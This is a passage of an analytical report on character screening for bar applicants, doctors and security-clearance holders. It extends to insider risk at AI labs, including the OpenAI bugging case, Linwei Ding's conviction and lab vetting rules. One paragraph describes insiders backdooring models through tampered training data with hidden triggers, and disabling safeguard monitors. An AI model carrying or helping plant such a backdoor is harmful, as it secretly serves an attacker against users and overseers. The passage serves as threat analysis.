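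The government appealed, and the federal appeals court in Washington, DC heard both disputes on 14 May 2026. The Justice Department's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, argued that courts cannot review a president's decision to revoke a clearance. *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals* (Curriden, 2026) reports that he said this would hold even for an order aimed at all Catholics or all Jews. Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* reports that he said the same about a revocation for refusing to pay a $1 million bribe. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*, James Pearce, a lawyer at a litigation group that followed the argument, thought the clearances gave the government its best chance of winning part of the appeal. The Knight Institute, a free-speech group that filed a brief supporting Zaid, lists his case as awaiting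 a decision.

### What makes character rules easy to abuse

Few of these exclusions broke the rules as officials then understood them, and the wording of the rules made the exclusions possible. The terms "good moral character", "infamous conduct", "sexual perversion" and "the national interest" do not specify which facts count, so a committee that disliked Communists or unmarried couples could exclude them while sincerely applying the standard. In *Konigsberg*, the Supreme Court noted that any definition of good character will reflect the prejudices of whoever writes it.

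A vague standard does more damage when applicants have to prove that they meet it. Konigsberg had to satisfy California's committee that he was not disloyal, so the state did not need to show that he was. Executive Order 10450 put civil servants in a similar position, and clearance officials must still resolve any doubt in favour of national security. One reasonable argument for this is that applicants know more about their pasts than anyone else does. But nobody can prove that they have no secret sympathies, so the rule helps officials most when they have the least evidence. The burden of proof matters less when the facts are not in dispute, which is why Benn was not helped by the requirement that Britain's regulator prove its case against a doctor.

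The people who judge character often have an interest in the result. Pennsylvania's county boards consisted of lawyers deciding how many competitors to admit, and the doctors on the General Medical Council were protecting medicine from cheap books and bonesetters. In the clearance cases, the interest was more personal. Strauss chose the board that judged Oppenheimer, and Trump revoked the clearances of people who had opposed him. An AI company that screened its own staff would have a similar conflict of interest whenever an employee criticised it, and some dismissals at AI companies have already led to disputes of this kind.

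Secrecy makes biased decisions hard to detect. Most bar committees publish neither their decisions nor how many people they refuse, and Levin found only seven jurisdictions that had recently published any figures. A report on New York's committees in the 1970s quoted a member who feared that publishing the figures would "ruin the mystique of the committee" by showing how rarely it refused anyone.

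Finally, judges have been reluctant to overrule these decisions. They are most reluctant over clearances, because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, lost his job after the Navy refused him a clearance over his criminal record and a past drinking problem. He appealed to a board that hears civil servants' complaints, but the Supreme Court ruled five to three that the board could not consider whether the Navy had been right to refuse the clearance. The Court reasoned that granting a clearance means predicting someone's future conduct, which takes expertise that outsiders lack, and that reviewers should not intervene unless Congress authorises them to.

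The evidence on prediction weakens that reasoning, because if nobody can forecast espionage well from a person's past, agencies have less expertise than the court assumed. Judges may still have good reasons to defer, since they rarely see the intelligence behind a decision and a wrongly restored clearance could do great harm. Those reasons support caution, but they do not justify treating every revocation as an expert forecast.

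### Whether courts and guidelines have solved the problem

Defenders of character screening can fairly reply that most of these abuses are old. State courts used the test from *Schware* to protect gay and cohabiting applicants. Levin, a critic of the inquiry, accepts that committees no longer seem to care much about cohabitation or marijuana, and that many states have written clearer standards. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled for an engineer who had lost his clearance based on statements from witnesses he could not question, and Eisenhower then gave contractors' employees a right to a hearing. Clearance officials now work from published guidelines.

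This reply mostly holds up for the bar. A state that refused someone today for being gay or divorced would very probably lose in court. But states still have some discretion, most obviously those that publish no standards. In 2022 Levin spoke to an applicant whose New York interviewer had asked whether her children had the same father. When Illinois refused to admit the white supremacist Matthew Hale in the 1990s, it used a power to exclude people for their opinions much like the one it had used against Anastaplo.

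Swisher goes further and argues that screening has never been stricter. He expected to find that courts had become more forgiving, but he counted more reported cases involving applicants with criminal records, and more reported refusals of them, than at any earlier time. These counts are weak evidence of greater strictness. The profession has grown enormously, and more people with convictions may now apply, so refusals could rise even if each applicant's chances improved. A criminal record is also better evidence of how a future lawyer will behave than a parent's birthplace, though its predictive value is small.

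The reply is much weaker for clearances. The guidelines bind the officials who decide ordinary cases, and a contractor's employee who loses a clearance over debts normally gets written reasons and a hearing. The people on Trump's March 2025 list got neither, because the president acted against them by name. The guidelines therefore didn't protect people in the cases where the motive was most open to suspicion.

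Courts have done better than the guidelines, and they now act faster than in the 1950s. Zaid won his injunction nine months after the order, whereas Konigsberg waited more than twenty years for a licence and the government took 68 years to reverse its decision on Oppenheimer. Ali could rule for Zaid despite *Egan* partly because the Supreme Court has treated constitutional claims differently. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a CIA technician said the agency had dismissed him for being gay. The Court held that he could bring constitutional claims even though the law gave the agency's director almost complete discretion over dismissals.

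In April 2026 another federal appeals court relied on *Egan* in rejecting a former Homeland Security employee's claim that officials had stalled his clearance in retaliation for complaints of disability discrimination, as Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports. A third court ruled that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence must allow appeals from fired officers who had worked on diversity programmes, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. The government has asked the full court to reconsider. Judges seem more willing to enforce a fair procedure than to question the resulting judgement.

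A lawsuit also helps only the person who brings it. Zaid is a specialist in clearance law with other lawyers ready to support him, and the four firms could afford top advocates. Nine other firms settled. An ordinary analyst or engineer whose employer needs government work would have even more reason to give in. If the appeals court in Washington accepts the government's argument, a president could revoke a clearance for any reason within that court's jurisdiction, regardless of the written guidelines. If it upholds Ali's ruling, people in Zaid's position who can show the president's motive will have a remedy. Zaid's motive evidence was unusually easy to find because Trump had named him in a public order.

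## Who is deterred by character questions

Character questions can do harm even when officials ask them in good faith and refuse almost nobody. Some law students and doctors put off treatment for depression or addiction because they expect to have to report it. Some people with a conviction never apply to law school. Figures on refusals don't measure these effects, so researchers have mostly had to ask people what they avoided and why.

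### Treatment that people avoid

In spring 2021 Organ, Jaffe and Bender (2022) invited more than 24,000 students at 39 American law schools to answer an anonymous survey. More than 5,000 (about 23%) responded. The same researchers had asked many of the same questions in 2014, when about 3,300 students at 15 schools responded.

| Share of law students who said that | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk to bar admission would discourage them from seeking help with drink or drugs | 63% | 60% |
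| The risk to bar admission would discourage them from seeking help with their mental health | 45% | 44% |
| Hiding a drink or drug problem would improve their chances of admission | 49% | 49% |
| Hiding a mental health problem would improve their chances of admission | 43% | 40% |

The risk to bar admission was the most common reason law students gave for not seeking help with alcohol or drug problems. For mental health problems, it ranked fourth in 2021, behind cost, a belief that they could cope alone, and the risk to their job or studies. Better bar questions would not remove those other obstacles.

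About two-thirds of the 2021 respondents had felt in the past year that they needed help with their mental health, and 43% of those, or about 29% of all respondents, had no counselling. The survey can't show how many of them would have sought help if the bar had not asked, because respondents were asked what would discourage them, not what had. Students with problems may also have been more willing than others to reply, or more reluctant. But some students do worry about the effect on their bar admission. Stearns, a dean of students in Miami, had heard from students on their way to an emergency room who wanted to know whether a hospital stay would affect it, as Stearns and Organ report in *Well-Being and Professional Identity*.

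In both surveys, third-year students were less willing than first-years to seek help, perhaps because they were closer to applying to the bar. In 2021, 64% of students said that the threat to a classmate's bar admission would discourage them from reporting the classmate's serious drink or drug problem to the school or a support service. So the bar's questions may help to hide the problems that examiners want to find.

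Surveys of doctors have produced similar figures. In a 2017 study by Liselotte Dyrbye and colleagues, nearly 40% of 5,829 American doctors said that concern about their licence would make them reluctant to seek treatment for a mental health condition. A year earlier, Katherine Gold and colleagues had surveyed 2,106 female doctors through a Facebook group. *Mental Health Screening in Lawyer Licensing* (Ambrose, Holland-Stergar and Engstrom, 2024) reports that 44% of the women who thought they had met the criteria for a mental disorder said they had not sought treatment because they did not want to report it to a medical board or hospital. Gold's survey is stronger evidence than the student surveys because it concerns treatment that people had actually avoided, but doctors who join a Facebook group and answer such a survey may not be typical.

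### How the questions penalise honesty

Questions about treatment also seem to have missed most of the people they were meant to find. Ambrose and colleagues cite studies from the 1990s suggesting that about a quarter of Connecticut's law students should have answered yes to the bar's mental health questions, while only about 4% of applicants did. In Gold's survey, only 6% of the doctors who had been diagnosed or treated had told their state. Some of the others may have lived in states that did not ask, but the gap is too large for that to fully explain it.

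A committee that looked more closely at applicants who answered yes was mostly examining the honest ones. The questions also favoured people who had avoided treatment. A student who drank heavily but had never seen a doctor about it could truthfully report no treatment, while a student who had been sober for two years after clinic treatment had to report it and might have to hand over medical records.

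Bar examiners reply that they hardly ever refuse anyone for this reason, and that treatment counts in an applicant's favour. They told Organ and colleagues that few such applicants face even a delay. That is probably true, since state bars refuse few applicants on any character ground. But most boards don't publish the numbers, so students rely on rumour. Applicants may also dread the investigation itself, even if it ends in admission, as it can include a psychological examination and a hearing.

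### The campaign to change the questions

In the mid-1990s about three-quarters of states asked bar applicants about outpatient mental health treatment. Critics argued that this broke the Americans with Disabilities Act, which forbids licensing bodies to screen out disabled people unless the screening is necessary. Several judges struck down questions about diagnoses, but in 1994 a federal judge in Texas held that asking about certain serious mental illnesses was necessary to make sure lawyers were capable. In 2014 the Justice Department found that Louisiana's questions broke the law, and the state agreed to ask about conduct instead. In 2019 the Conference of Chief Justices, which represents the states' top judges, urged every state to stop asking about diagnosis and treatment.

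Ambrose and colleagues collected the application forms of all 50 states and the District of Columbia in 2024. Six states still asked about particular disorders or addiction, down from 13 in 2019, and seven asked nothing about mental health. Most of the others asked whether a condition impaired the applicant's ability to practise, or whether the applicant had ever used a condition to excuse their conduct.

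In April 2026 NCBE dropped its question about any "condition or impairment" that affects an applicant's ability to practise. Applicants who answered yes and were in treatment had also been required to name their doctors. Two narrower questions remain. One covers misconduct in the past three years that resulted from drink or drugs, whether or not the applicant has sought help. The other is whether, in the past five years, the applicant has told an official inquiry that a medical condition or addiction explained their conduct.

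The new form still requires some applicants to disclose mental health problems, so Montorio-Archer (2026) slightly overstates the change in *The Mental Health Question* by writing that the form eliminates the requirement. A student who told a university panel that depression caused their misconduct must still report it, but one who gave the panel no explanation need not. According to ABA Journal's *NCBE updates character report, changes questions related to mental health*, the new questions could appear on some states' forms from autumn 2026, but each state decides what to ask. Jaffe and Stearns's review of the states that year found that Alaska, Georgia and South Carolina still asked about conditions that impair an applicant.

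Nora Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor and co-author of the 2024 study of state forms, said there was no reliable evidence that an applicant's mental health affects their competence, according to Reuters' *US Bar Group Scraps Questions on Mental Health from Lawyer Fitness Review* (2026). The Connecticut study did find a weak link between mental health and minor discipline, but about 94% of the applicants who reported a problem would never face discipline.

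In medicine, the campaign's main organiser is a foundation named after Lorna Breen, a New York emergency doctor who died by suicide in April 2020. It gives a badge to licensing boards and hospitals that remove intrusive mental health questions from their forms. The American Hospital Association's notice *Foundation recognizes organizations as champions of well-being* reported that 34 state medical boards had the badge in February 2025. By August 2026, 44 of the roughly 70 boards in the states and territories had it, according to Simmons (2026), in *Wellbeing First for Healthcare*. Only nine nursing boards had it, although America has several times as many nurses as doctors.

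### Whether new questions change behaviour

The foundation counts forms, so its figures can't show whether more doctors now seek treatment. There is some indirect evidence for law students. Jaffe and Stearns, who have campaigned for years to change the questions, graded each state's form in 2023, and Organ compared those grades with the students' answers from 2021.

| State's questions | Students who would hide a mental health problem | Students who would hide a drink or drug problem |
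|---|---|---|
| None, or about conduct only (A or B) | 37.3% | 47.5% |
| About conditions or impairments (C) | 42.6% | 51.8% |
| Most intrusive (F) | 47.1% | 55.9% |

The pattern is what the campaigners would expect, but it is a correlation, and the bottom row covers only three states (Florida, Georgia and Nevada). Some states may also have changed their forms between the survey and the grading. Dyrbye and colleagues found a similar difference among doctors, whose odds of being reluctant to seek help were about 20% higher in states with more intrusive forms.

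Even in the states with the best grades, more than a third of students thought it safer to hide a mental health problem. What boards tell students may matter as much as what the form asks. Two of the law schools where the fewest students wanted to hide a problem are in Minnesota, where board members tell first-year students that getting help will count in their favour. Minnesota was still asking about a few diagnoses, such as kleptomania and compulsive gambling, in 2024. The schools also had their own programmes, so the result can't be credited to the board alone.

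All these figures concern what people say they would do. State medical boards changed their forms at different times, so researchers could run a much better test by comparing doctors' use of mental health care in each state before and after the change.

### People with criminal records

More than 70 million Americans have a criminal record. For a 2019 report, Cohn and colleagues surveyed 88 of them, 47 of whom were considering law school. More than half of those asked why they had not yet applied named the bar's character test among their top three reasons. One had never tried, writing that because of a felony "there was no chance". The sample was small and not random, and it can't show how many people had ruled out law before the survey.

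Many people with felony convictions who were deterred by character questions were probably too pessimistic, because most states don't automatically reject applicants with felonies. In 2018 Washington's Supreme Court explained why it had admitted Tarra Simmons, who had been to prison for drug and theft offences, after the state bar's character board recommended refusing her. But applicants have to spend three years and a large sum on law school before finding out whether they will be admitted.

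Law schools also screen applicants. All 20 of California's nationally accredited schools ask about criminal records, and 15 ask about charges that ended in acquittal, which the state bar does not ask about. Cohn and colleagues interviewed ten admissions officers, eight of whom considered whether an applicant would pass a bar's character review. They had little information about how the bar decides, because California seals those decisions. A school that overestimates how strict the bar is will therefore reject people the bar would have accepted.

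Research on reoffending suggests that schools and bars could ask for less. Young people with a single offence who do not reoffend for roughly ten years are then about as likely as anyone else to be arrested. Most people with three or more convictions do not reach that level of risk even after 25 years. NCBE asks for every conviction on its form, however old.

### Debt

Legomsky's *Law Student Debt + Public Interest Career = Character and Fitness Fail* describes Hassan Griffin, a former stockbroker who graduated from law school in 2008. He owed $170,000 in student loans and $16,500 on credit cards, and had failed Ohio's bar exam three times. He worked 24 to 32 hours a week at a public defender's office for $12 an hour, or at most about $20,000 a year before tax, and hoped the office would hire him full-time once he passed.

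The local bar committee interviewed Griffin and approved his character. The state board then opened its own investigation and recommended refusing him because he had no plan or ability to repay his debts. In 2011 Ohio's Supreme Court agreed, finding that he had "neglected his personal financial obligations" by keeping his part-time job instead of looking for full-time work. The court had overruled the board in only one of 48 cases between 1993 and 2005.

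The decision had some logic, because overdue accounts were associated with later discipline in Connecticut and Griffin had paid nothing towards his student loans. But the court was partly penalising him for choosing to work for poor defendants, and the refusal kept him out of the work most likely to let him repay the debt. Legomsky thinks the court applied its rules properly but the result was unjust, because the rules don't account for tuition fees or the shortage of well-paid legal jobs at the time. Griffin moved to Arizona, passed the bar exam there and got a licence.

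Student loans count against poorer applicants in particular, because a student whose parents pay the fees has no loan to fall behind on. NCBE asks applicants about overdue debts but not about who paid for law school.

### Race and national origin

Cohn and colleagues write that questions about criminal records "undoubtedly" have a worse effect on applicants of colour. The evidence is strong that Black applicants are more likely to have to answer yes. Black people make up 6% of California's population but 18.5% of those arrested for felonies. At five of six State University of New York colleges in an earlier study, Black applicants' share of those who ticked the felony box was two to three times their share of all applicants.

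Most bars publish no figures on refusals, let alone by race, so it is much harder to establish whether they also refuse Black applicants more often. Refusals are so rare that even a large disparity would involve few people. Any effect on who applies, and on who has to sit through a hearing, could involve far more.

Security clearances raise a similar problem over national origin. The guidelines treat close ties to foreign relatives as a possible concern because foreign intelligence services do put pressure on people through their relatives. An engineer with parents in China or Iran therefore has more to explain than a colleague whose family has lived in Ohio for generations. But nearly everyone with relatives abroad is loyal, and applicants can't do much about where their parents live. The published refusal rates are for whole agencies, so they don't show which groups are most affected. Appeals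 courts have also mostly read *Egan* as preventing judges from deciding whether a refusal was discriminatory under employment law, so few such claims get far enough for the evidence to come out.

### Whom the questions keep away

Supporters of character screening see it as a benefit if the form deters dishonest people. The surveys can't show whether it does, because they don't measure whether the people who stayed away would have been honest lawyers.

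Character questions deter people according to what they would have to disclose, regardless of what they intend to do. Someone with a clean record who plans to steal from clients has nothing to disclose. Two people with the same old theft conviction face the same question even if only one of them has changed, and the one who hasn't may be more willing to lie. If people with convictions who stay away would have been disciplined at the rate the Connecticut study found for lawyers with convictions, more than 96 in 100 of them would never have faced discipline. But that rate comes from people who applied and were admitted, and those who never apply may have worse records.

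States could learn more by following what happens when they drop a question. If a state stopped asking about old convictions, researchers could see whether more people with records applied and how many of them the state later disciplined. They would have to wait for the disciplinary data, because complaints tend to come long after admission.

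## Insider misconduct and staff vetting at AI labs

Nobody needs a licence to work at a frontier AI lab, and most jobs there don't require a security clearance, so each company decides for itself whom to trust. This became more urgent in October 2026, when the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of bugging a room where the company's leaders met.

### What staff could do

The most obvious crime is copying a model's weights. Customers use a model through the company's servers, so the company can refuse a request or close an account. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and train away its safeguards, and the company cannot get the copy back. Staff can also leak research, such as training methods or chip designs, which is easier because they remember some of it when they change jobs.

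An employee with the right access could also weaken a model's safeguards or switch off the systems that monitor how people use it. Colleagues might take a deliberate change for an honest mistake.

An insider could also train a model to serve someone secretly. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage usually shows up in performance tests, but subversion is harder to find. A subverted model might behave normally until it meets a hidden trigger, such as a particular phrase. Banerjee and Aarne thought the most sophisticated version might soon be possible, in which the model pursues the attacker's interests in many situations without needing a trigger. A reviewer can search ordinary software for a malicious line, but a model learns its behaviour from training data, and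 tampering with that data may leave no obvious trace. A subverted model could also do more harm than a stolen one, because banks and government departments would keep relying on it.

Some harmful decisions inside a lab are not insider misconduct. An executive who releases a model too early or spends too little on security may do more damage than a thief, but has the authority to decide, and colleagues know about the decision. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that staff had complained to OpenAI's leaders and board since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, including against insiders. If the critics are right, the fault lay in management's priorities,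 which are for boards, regulators and courts to correct, and checking the engineers' pasts would not have helped.

A chief executive who secretly had a model trained to favour them would be committing insider misconduct just as an engineer would, because neither the board nor the users had agreed to it. Vetting would be least likely to catch the chief executive, since the people who do the vetting work for them.

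### The bug at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, joined OpenAI in July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that someone had put it there about two days earlier. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan on several dates near the room, which he was not authorized to use. On 5 October, he was filmed looking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. Prosecutors charged him with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

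Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens recorded at OpenAI in September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) adds that prosecutors say they found AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, which he had sorted by date and content. Prosecutors also say he used an internal AI tool to look up documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

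A member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia, according to the court filing described in ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). He allegedly answered that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares vested. Prosecutors have not settled on a motive, but they suggested that he wanted to improve his own business prospects, to help a foreign government, "or both" (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had taken model weights, source code or customer data.

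Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer, David Rizk, argued in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors view his one-way flight to Saudi Arabia, booked for 12 October, as a planned escape. His lawyers say he bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, to spend his paternity leave there, and had a US citizenship interview scheduled for November. Prosecutors also stress that a Saudi military official rebooked his wife's flight after the arrest. The defence says the official is her brother-in-law, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report.

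The magistrate judge, Alex Tse, first held Alfozan in jail as a flight risk, partly because the Saudi consulate had offered to pay whatever bail the court set. On 24 November he ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes the judge as saying that the government had "no spy story". Three friends guaranteed half of the bond, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Prosecutors asked the court the next day to return Alfozan to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives 3 December as the hearing date. No court has convicted him, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*.

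Even if the allegations against the former OpenAI employee accused of bugging a conference room are true, a check like the bar's, on arrests, debts and lies, would probably have found nothing when OpenAI hired him. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) reports his lawyers' account that he had lived in the United States for 15 years, studied at MIT and Berkeley, and been a permanent resident since 2020. His LinkedIn profile, cited in Combs's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'* (2026), also lists work at Meta.

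A clearance investigator, who also asks about foreign property and contact with foreign officials, would have had more information. Prosecutors say Alfozan had at least two Saudi bank accounts. They date his messages with the royal to "throughout 2025 and 2026", so some may have come before OpenAI hired him. But foreign ties in general are a very poor warning sign at an AI lab. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Even if every future spy came from that group, its members would be only 1.4 times as likely to spy as the average researcher. A question about recent contact with foreign officials would flag far fewer people and might be worth asking, although someone planning to spy could leave the contact out.

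Someone eventually noticed a device behind a television, and cameras had recorded who went near it. Both safeguards would have worked regardless of Alfozan's past.

### Linwei Ding at Google

The Google case has gone through a trial. Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019, and he worked on its systems for training AI models. From May 2022, he copied thousands of pages of confidential material about Google's chips and the software that runs them. He pasted text into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Within weeks of the first uploads, a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer. He later founded his own AI company in China while still working for Google.

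In December 2023 Google noticed that Ding had uploaded more files and questioned him. He said he had wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month the company learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Google searched its network history only after that, and found the earlier uploads. Investigators found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office door on days when Ding was in China.

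In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyers had argued that Google did not protect the documents well enough for them to count as trade secrets. The jury disagreed, but his lawyers had identified a weakness. If many people have a legitimate reason to open material, an engineer can copy it for a year without anyone noticing.

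Judging by the public evidence, a character check in 2019 would not have stopped Ding. He had worked at Google for about three years before he took anything, and the job offer that seems to have influenced him came after he was hired. Most Americans with security clearances who spied for foreign governments had also been in their jobs for some time before they began. Evidence that would have exposed Ding was in Google's logs for a year and a half before the company looked.

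### People who leave and people whom labs dismiss

Ding took files to build a competing company. A more ordinary version of this problem is a researcher moving to a rival lab. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had poached xAI staff and encouraged them to bring source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) reports her saying that the evidence could point to theft by former xAI employees, but not by OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she dismissed an amended version for good in June, reasoning that asking new hires about past work is different from encouraging theft.

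No court has decided whether those employees stole anything. But screening at hiring would be poorly suited to finding people like them, because the temptation comes when they leave. Their next employer was the most likely to learn something from their conduct, but it might also have benefited from any theft.

Misconduct is hardest to judge when a lab dismisses its own safety staff. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*, reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling confidential information. A company has good reason to enforce confidentiality rules, especially if foreign governments want to spy on it. The objection is that outsiders can test a lab's safety claims only if someone inside can talk to them, so the same rules can shield the company from scrutiny. The allegation also comes from an employer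 judging its own critics or colleagues, and no court has tested it.

In an earlier case, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, accusing him of leaking. He said he had shared a document about safety preparations with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company had given him a warning after he wrote to its board that its protections against foreign spies were inadequate. OpenAI said that raising those concerns had not led to his dismissal, and it disputed his description of its security. Outsiders cannot settle which account is right without the documents, but some of what he said about security resembles what other employees told Reuters two years later.

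A character screen would not have flagged any of these researchers in advance, unless their records contained something that nobody has mentioned. People who share documents because they are worried about safety are likely to have clean records and to score well on tests of conscientiousness and concern for others. A lab could ask applicants whether they would ever break a confidentiality rule on principle, but if it rejected those who honestly said yes, it would turn away the people most likely to report dangerous conduct there.

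### How the labs check their staff

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), a November 2026 Financial Times investigation, describes how technology companies were trying to catch up with foreign spies. The labs have publicly said much more about buildings and job titles than about how they vet people.

OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security since August 2025, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA. Its offices have turnstiles, "tented spaces" and meeting rooms for visitors that are separate from private ones. Staff complaints suggest that the greater weakness was in its computer systems. OpenAI kept most of its code in one place, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their work. AI agents can now search that much material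 quickly. OpenAI says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls, and that the shared code does not include model weights. According to one of Reuters' sources, the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026.

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. It has recruited former intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. The emphasis on insiders is fairly new. When Anthropic adopted stricter security for its most capable models in May 2025, it required two people to approve access to their weights but said the standard did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders.

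Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for tighter protection of weights as models become more dangerous but gives little guidance on whom to trust with them. After Ding's indictment in 2024, Google said that it had strict safeguards against theft and had itself referred the case to the authorities.

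These measures mostly limit what staff can access and record what they do, which fits the evidence from other fields about which safeguards work. The companies have published little about what their vetting covers, how many applicants fail it or whether anyone can appeal, so outsiders could not tell if a lab used its checks to remove a critic.

Former intelligence officers know how foreign services approach people, which very few software managers do. They are probably most useful for training staff to recognise these approaches and investigating any that are reported. It is less clear that they can pick out future traitors among job applicants, since their former agencies have not done so reliably.

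In the filing it made before its November 2026 public offering, Anthropic told investors that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. North Korea, for example, has placed many IT workers in American companies using stolen or borrowed identities. Anthropic also warned that rivals and state-backed groups might pressure its employees.

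A character check does nothing to stop such an applicant and may even help them, because it will come back clean if the name and history belong to a real person with no arrests or debts. The employer has to confirm that the person doing the job is the one in the records, by checking documents and meeting applicants in person. This is much easier than predicting conduct, because the employer can find out the answer before hiring. Of the forms of vetting that labs have described, identity checks have the strongest case.

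### The rules in force

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to protect their most capable models and the systems that run them. Companies can show that they comply by signing the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers insider threats. Meta refused to sign.

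Signatories promise to run background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, might reasonably gain such access, or manage the systems that control it. They also promise to train staff to recognise and report insider threats, and to check training data for signs of tampering. A company may use other measures if they achieve the same aims. The Code does not define a background check, so a lab could probably comply by searching criminal records, which would have found nothing against Alfozan or Ding. But it does target the checks at people with access to the weights rather than the whole workforce.

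The Code also bears on the dismissals, because signatories promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks from their models. That would protect someone who went to a regulator, but not obviously someone who showed a document to outside researchers.

American policy on vetting lab staff is looser and has moved in two directions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in early June, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", as well as sharing intelligence about threats and improving the security of data centres. The memorandum does not require labs to accept help or agencies to offer help with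 vetting.

The 120 days ended in early October, and little is publicly known about what happened next on vetting. The government has become more interested in insiders, though. When prosecutors announced Alfozan's arrest, FBI director Kash Patel called protecting this research one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, used the case to praise a new Super Intelligence Force, but neither he nor Patel mentioned vetting.

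Labs might want the government's help partly because of California law, which applies to most of them. If an employer pays an outside firm to investigate an applicant, the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires the employer to explain the inquiry in writing, get the applicant's permission and let them ask for a copy of the report. A witness from the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because they would have to show a suspected spy what they knew. The complaint is reasonable in the few cases that involve suspected spies, but the law gives all other applicants a chance to see the evidence and correct it, which applicants for clearances and bar licences have often had to fight for.

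American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country. On 12 June, about a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department took a much blunter approach and told Anthropic that it would need a licence to give any foreign person, anywhere, access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign staff. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. Just Security points out that the settlement covered only those two models, so the government could do the same to another lab. The article also cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, until the industry objected.

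As a safeguard against insiders, the June order had the weaknesses of a character test, though it did not assess anyone's character. It treated foreign employees alike, whether or not they had given cause for concern, and left out all Americans, although most of the known spies in the United States government have been citizens. It also would not have covered Alfozan, the one lab employee whom prosecutors have linked to a foreign royal family. Alfozan had been a permanent resident since 2020, and export rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons.

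## What character screening could add at an AI lab

Proposals for checking AI staff borrow from the systems used for doctors, lawyers and clearance holders. Some writers want governments to license AI engineers. Others want labs to vet people according to how much they can access, or want the government to do the vetting. Nobody has shown that checking someone's past can identify rare offenders, so each proposal needs some other benefit to justify adopting it.

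### A licence for AI engineers

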